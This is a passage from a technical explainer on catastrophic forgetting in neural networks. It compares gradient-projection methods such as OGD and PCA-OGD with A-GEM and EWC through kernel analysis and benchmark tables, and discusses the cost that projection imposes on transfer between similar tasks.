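A small enough step still lowers task B's loss, because the inner product of g and g̃ is ‖g̃‖². But if g lies entirely within the stored directions, g̃ is zero and the network stops learning.

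Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 gradients in their MNIST experiments and found little benefit from storing more. Each gradient has one entry per weight, so storing 200 gradients for a network with a billion weights would require storing 200 billion numbers. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that the computation per update grows in the same proportion.

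### The overlap matrix after projection

Let P be the matrix whose columns are the stored vectors, and let T = I − PPᵀ, which removes any component along them. Training on task B can now use only the projected tangent features Φ_B T, and the overlap matrix becomes

V_Aᵀ T V_B = O − V_Aᵀ P Pᵀ V_B.

If the stored vectors span all of task A's tangent features, V_Aᵀ T is zero and there is no overlap left.

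Projection also forces the weights to move farther to correct the same residual, because it shrinks task B's kernel from Φ_B Φ_Bᵀ to Φ_B T Φ_Bᵀ. If the memory covers only part of task A, this extra movement can cause more forgetting than the projection prevents.

Suppose task A again has the tangent features (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Task B has the single feature (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and a residual of 1, and the network fits it exactly.

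| Features in memory | Norm of the overlap matrix | Distance the weights move | Squared drift on task A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1 | 3.65 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.30 | 9.30 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.64 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |

Storing only the weaker feature reduces the overlap but more than doubles the squared drift, because more of the movement is then along the direction to which task A is most sensitive.

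### The no-forgetting theorem

The 2020 theorem by Bennani and colleagues applies to each stored example separately. With a fixed kernel, if the memory contains the tangent feature ∇f(x) of a training input x from task A, the network's output on x stays at f_A(x) after any number of later tasks. This is because every later update is perpendicular to ∇f(x), and in the lazy regime the output changes only when the weights move along ∇f(x).

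The result holds however similar the later tasks are to task A, and whatever their labels, but it covers only stored training inputs. The output on a new input can still drift if part of that input's tangent feature lies outside the stored directions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the network can learn task B. Suppose a network with one output and a complete memory is trained on a task B that pairs task A's images with new labels. The projected kernel is then zero, so the network learns nothing from task B.

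Bennani and colleagues tested how much the fixed kernel matters in practice by comparing OGD with a variant, OGD+, which keeps some old examples and recomputes their tangent features at the end of each task. The table shows average forgetting in percentage points of accuracy.

| Benchmark | Weights per training example in a task | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
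| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200 (bird photographs) | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the features halved forgetting on Rotated MNIST but made no difference on the two benchmarks with many weights per example, where the kernel should change less. The algorithm as printed keeps the old features and adds the new ones, so some of the gain may come from protecting more directions.

OGD still forgot a good deal on Split CIFAR-100 and CUB200. Limited memory is a likely cause, since the theorem's guarantee covers only stored examples. In a separate test on only those examples, accuracy changed less in wider networks, as the theorem predicts.

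Networks of practical width may not meet the theorem's main condition. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, found that the weights of fully trained image classifiers moved substantially, even in networks wider than those in common use. They still expected constraints like OGD to reduce forgetting more than extra width would, but they did not test OGD.

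### Storing the leading directions

OGD chooses its examples at random, so it can miss the directions to which task A is most sensitive. Doan and colleagues' alternative, PCA-OGD, computes the tangent features of a larger sample, usually 3,000 examples. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find their d leading directions, the first d columns of V_A, and stores only those. In the two-task bound on drift, this lowers task A's greatest sensitivity from σ_A,1 to σ_A,d+1.

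The method needs singular values that fall steeply after the first few. Fifty directions captured 81% of the variance in tangent features on Rotated MNIST and 72% on Split CIFAR, but only 53% on Permuted MNIST, where random shuffling removes the patterns that tasks share. On Rotated MNIST, PCA-OGD with a memory of 100 directions matched OGD with 200.

Doan and colleagues also built a linear regression problem with nearly equal singular values, in which 25 directions captured only 26% of the variance. OGD forgot almost nothing, whereas PCA-OGD's test loss on earlier tasks varied sharply. The flat spectrum explains why PCA-OGD had no advantage, but not why it did worse, because the leading 25 directions always capture at least as much of the sample's variance as any other 25.

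GEM changes an update only if it conflicts with an old task, whereas GEM-NT ("GEM No Transfer") always removes the update's components along old tasks' loss gradients, even when they would help those tasks. GEM-NT stores examples instead of gradients, so it can recompute the gradients at the current weights. But it protects only one averaged direction per task, and that direction mostly reflects the examples with the largest remaining errors. On Rotated MNIST, PCA-OGD left less overlap than either OGD or GEM-NT, and plain training left the most.

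### The benchmark results

Doan and colleagues compared these projection methods with EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, and A-GEM, a faster version of GEM. A-GEM compares each update with the average loss gradient on stored old examples, and removes the update's component along that gradient only if the two conflict.

Each cell shows average forgetting in percentage points, followed in brackets by the final accuracy averaged over all tasks, in percent.

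| Benchmark | No protection | OGD | PCA-OGD | A-GEM | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 29.6 (66.1) | 16.5 (77.4) | 11.7 (82.1) | 9.9 (83.5) | 13.4 (76.2) |
| Permuted MNIST | 14.9 (76.8) | 9.7 (81.0) | 9.1 (81.4) | 7.3 (83.4) | 3.8 (79.7) |
| Split MNIST | 2.0 (95.1) | 0.4 (96.1) | 0.3 (96.0) | 2.8 (94.3) | 2.1 (95.1) |
| Split CIFAR | 22.7 (56.1) | 8.3 (69.8) | 5.4 (72.7) | 31.4 (47.6) | 6.6 (65.5) |

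PCA-OGD cut forgetting by 76% on Split CIFAR, 61% on Rotated MNIST and 39% on Permuted MNIST. Final accuracy also rose, so the drop in forgetting was not merely a result of learning less. The smaller reduction on Permuted MNIST fits the idea that overlap causes forgetting, since the first two tasks overlapped far less there than on Rotated MNIST. Plain training also led to about half as much forgetting on Permuted MNIST as on Rotated MNIST, although the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

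A-GEM's result on Rotated MNIST shows that a network can forget less without giving up all the shared directions. Doan and colleagues attribute its success to recomputing old gradients, whereas OGD and PCA-OGD rely on outdated ones. A-GEM also allows changes that help earlier tasks, which may also have mattered because neighbouring rotations need much the same answers. On Split CIFAR, however, A-GEM forgot more than plain training did.

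EWC's low forgetting on Permuted MNIST came partly from learning less. It reached only 76% accuracy on the last of the 15 tasks, compared with about 90% for each of the other methods.

The averages also don't show that, on Permuted MNIST, both projection methods forgot more of the first task than plain training did. After all 15 tasks, accuracy on the first was 57% with plain training, 46% with OGD and 35% with PCA-OGD. All three methods learn the first task in the same way, because there are no earlier tasks to protect, so the differences must come from forgetting. Doan and colleagues explain that PCA-OGD would need many more directions on this benchmark. That could explain why it did worse than OGD, but not why both did worse than plain training.

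With incomplete coverage, training could have moved the weights farther along unprotected directions, as in the three-weight example. The stored gradients may also have become outdated over the long sequence. In 2019, Farajtabar and colleagues used only five permuted tasks, and OGD raised final accuracy on the first task from 61% to 80%. Their experiment also used a different amount of data and memory, so sequence length may not be the only reason for the difference.

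### Forgetting partway through training

The drift formula used so far describes the end of training on task B. For squared loss with very small steps, a fixed kernel and no ridge penalty, the drift after training for a time t is

δ_A(t) = K_AB K_BB⁻¹ (I − e^(−K_BB t)) r_B.

The drift starts at zero and approaches its final value as the exponential decays. If projection makes the cross-task kernel K_AB zero, the drift stays at zero.

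In *Understanding the Dynamics of Forgetting and Generalization in Continual Learning*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of kernel analysis to bound forgetting on new examples during training. Forgetting is the difference between a later error and an earlier one, so bounding it from above requires an upper bound on the later error and a lower bound on the earlier one. They conclude that making the cross-task kernel smaller and lowering the loss's Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply the loss can change, together reduce forgetting and improve generalisation.

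Their method, also called OGD+, resembles the 2020 variant. It evaluates gradients on all earlier samples using the model from the most recent task, then removes those gradient directions from each new update. A further version, orthogonal penalized gradient descent, also penalizes the size of the gradient. They report that experiments on several benchmarks support the theory and this version.

### Reducing overlap without projection

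Some researchers try to design networks in which tasks interfere less from the start. One example is the elephant network described earlier, which makes the kernel small between dissimilar inputs.

*TFGN* (2026) describes a language-model architecture whose gradients on different kinds of text are nearly perpendicular, with no projection or penalty. The exceptions were related pairs, such as Python and JavaScript, or general prose and biomedical text. In a model with eight billion parameters, training on Python alone reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on unseen JavaScript by 27%. This suggests that a network can benefit from overlap between related tasks while having little overlap between unrelated ones.

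*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Continual Learning* (2024) also uses kernel theory to derive measures of how well a pretrained model will perform when fine-tuning on a series of tasks updates only a few of its weights.

Hidekel and Raviv's penalty on vulnerable output patterns is a softer form of protection than projection, because it discourages drift instead of forbidding it.

### The cost to transfer

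Projection blocks helpful drift along with harmful drift. In the earlier one-weight example, training on a task B target of 0.9 cut task A's loss from 0.08 to 0.005. OGD protects the only weight, so task A's loss stays at 0.08 and the network cannot learn task B.

Projection makes task B harder to learn as the tasks' features become more alike. Suppose each task has one feature vector of length 1, and c is the cosine between them. After projection, the remaining part of task B's feature has length √(1 − c²). The weights must then move 1/√(1 − c²) times as far to correct a given residual, and each gradient step removes only 1 − c² times as much of the error as it would without projection. At c = 0.9, the weights move 2.3 times as far and learning is about five times slower. At c = 1, learning stops. The no-forgetting theorem also requires the kernel to stay fixed, which is less likely when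 the weights move farther.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) describes the same problem more generally. Projection confines learning on each new task to a smaller subspace and prevents it from improving performance on old tasks. Projection works especially badly when the tasks' inputs overlap heavily.

*CoDe-LoRA* (October 2026) measured part of this drawback in language models by examining O-LoRA, which uses a penalty to keep each task's low-rank correction nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. About 5% of each update's energy, or squared size, lay in the earlier tasks' subspaces without the penalty, and about 0.5% with it. Removing the penalty raised the average score for transfer to the next task from 43.7 to 49.5, so a small shared part of the update contributed noticeably to transfer. This comparison used one task order and one random seed. The penalty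 did more harm when the tasks were more similar. *Octopus* (2026), which uses a related projection method for models that handle images and text, also lists worse performance on very similar tasks as a limitation.

Several methods therefore relax the projection. *TRGP* (2022) selects the old tasks most related to the new one and lets the network reuse their frozen weights in rescaled form. *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (2022) looks for cases where an update could improve an old task, requiring that much of the new gradient lies in the old task's subspace and that it does not conflict with the old gradient. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (Yang, 2023) proposes another relaxation, and *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) lists several more that aim to restore transfer and make new tasks easier to learn.

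When tasks agree along their shared directions, removing the overlap can cost more than the forgetting it prevents.

### Why successful projection does not settle the question of similarity

The benchmark results are good evidence that shared directions cause forgetting, because the tasks and the network stayed the same while the training method changed. A stricter test would also remove an equal number of unrelated directions, to check that the benefit does not come from restricting the updates alone. Kallel and colleagues made a similar comparison when they undid weight changes after training, and found that the choice of directions mattered.

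But these results do not show that similar tasks cause more forgetting than dissimilar ones. Projection experiments can show that forgetting requires overlap, but not which pairs of tasks have the most harmful combination of overlap and residual.

Farajtabar and colleagues' 2019 experiment on rotated digits tests the effect of similarity more directly. They trained networks on upright digits and then on digits rotated by a fixed angle, using the same training procedure at every angle. Doan and colleagues' plot of forgetting against overlap does not include this comparison. Accuracy on the upright digits fell as the angle increased, so forgetting rose as the tasks became less similar. All the methods, including OGD, did much worse beyond 90 degrees.

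They did not measure the overlap at each angle, but it probably shrank as the images became less alike. Forgetting still rose, probably because the residual grew. A network trained on upright digits will misread many that are upside down. With a fixed kernel and a complete memory, OGD would have kept its outputs on the upright training digits unchanged at any angle. Its failure at large angles suggests that the 200 stored gradients covered too few directions, or that the weights moved so far that those gradients were out of date. A larger residual makes both problems worse.
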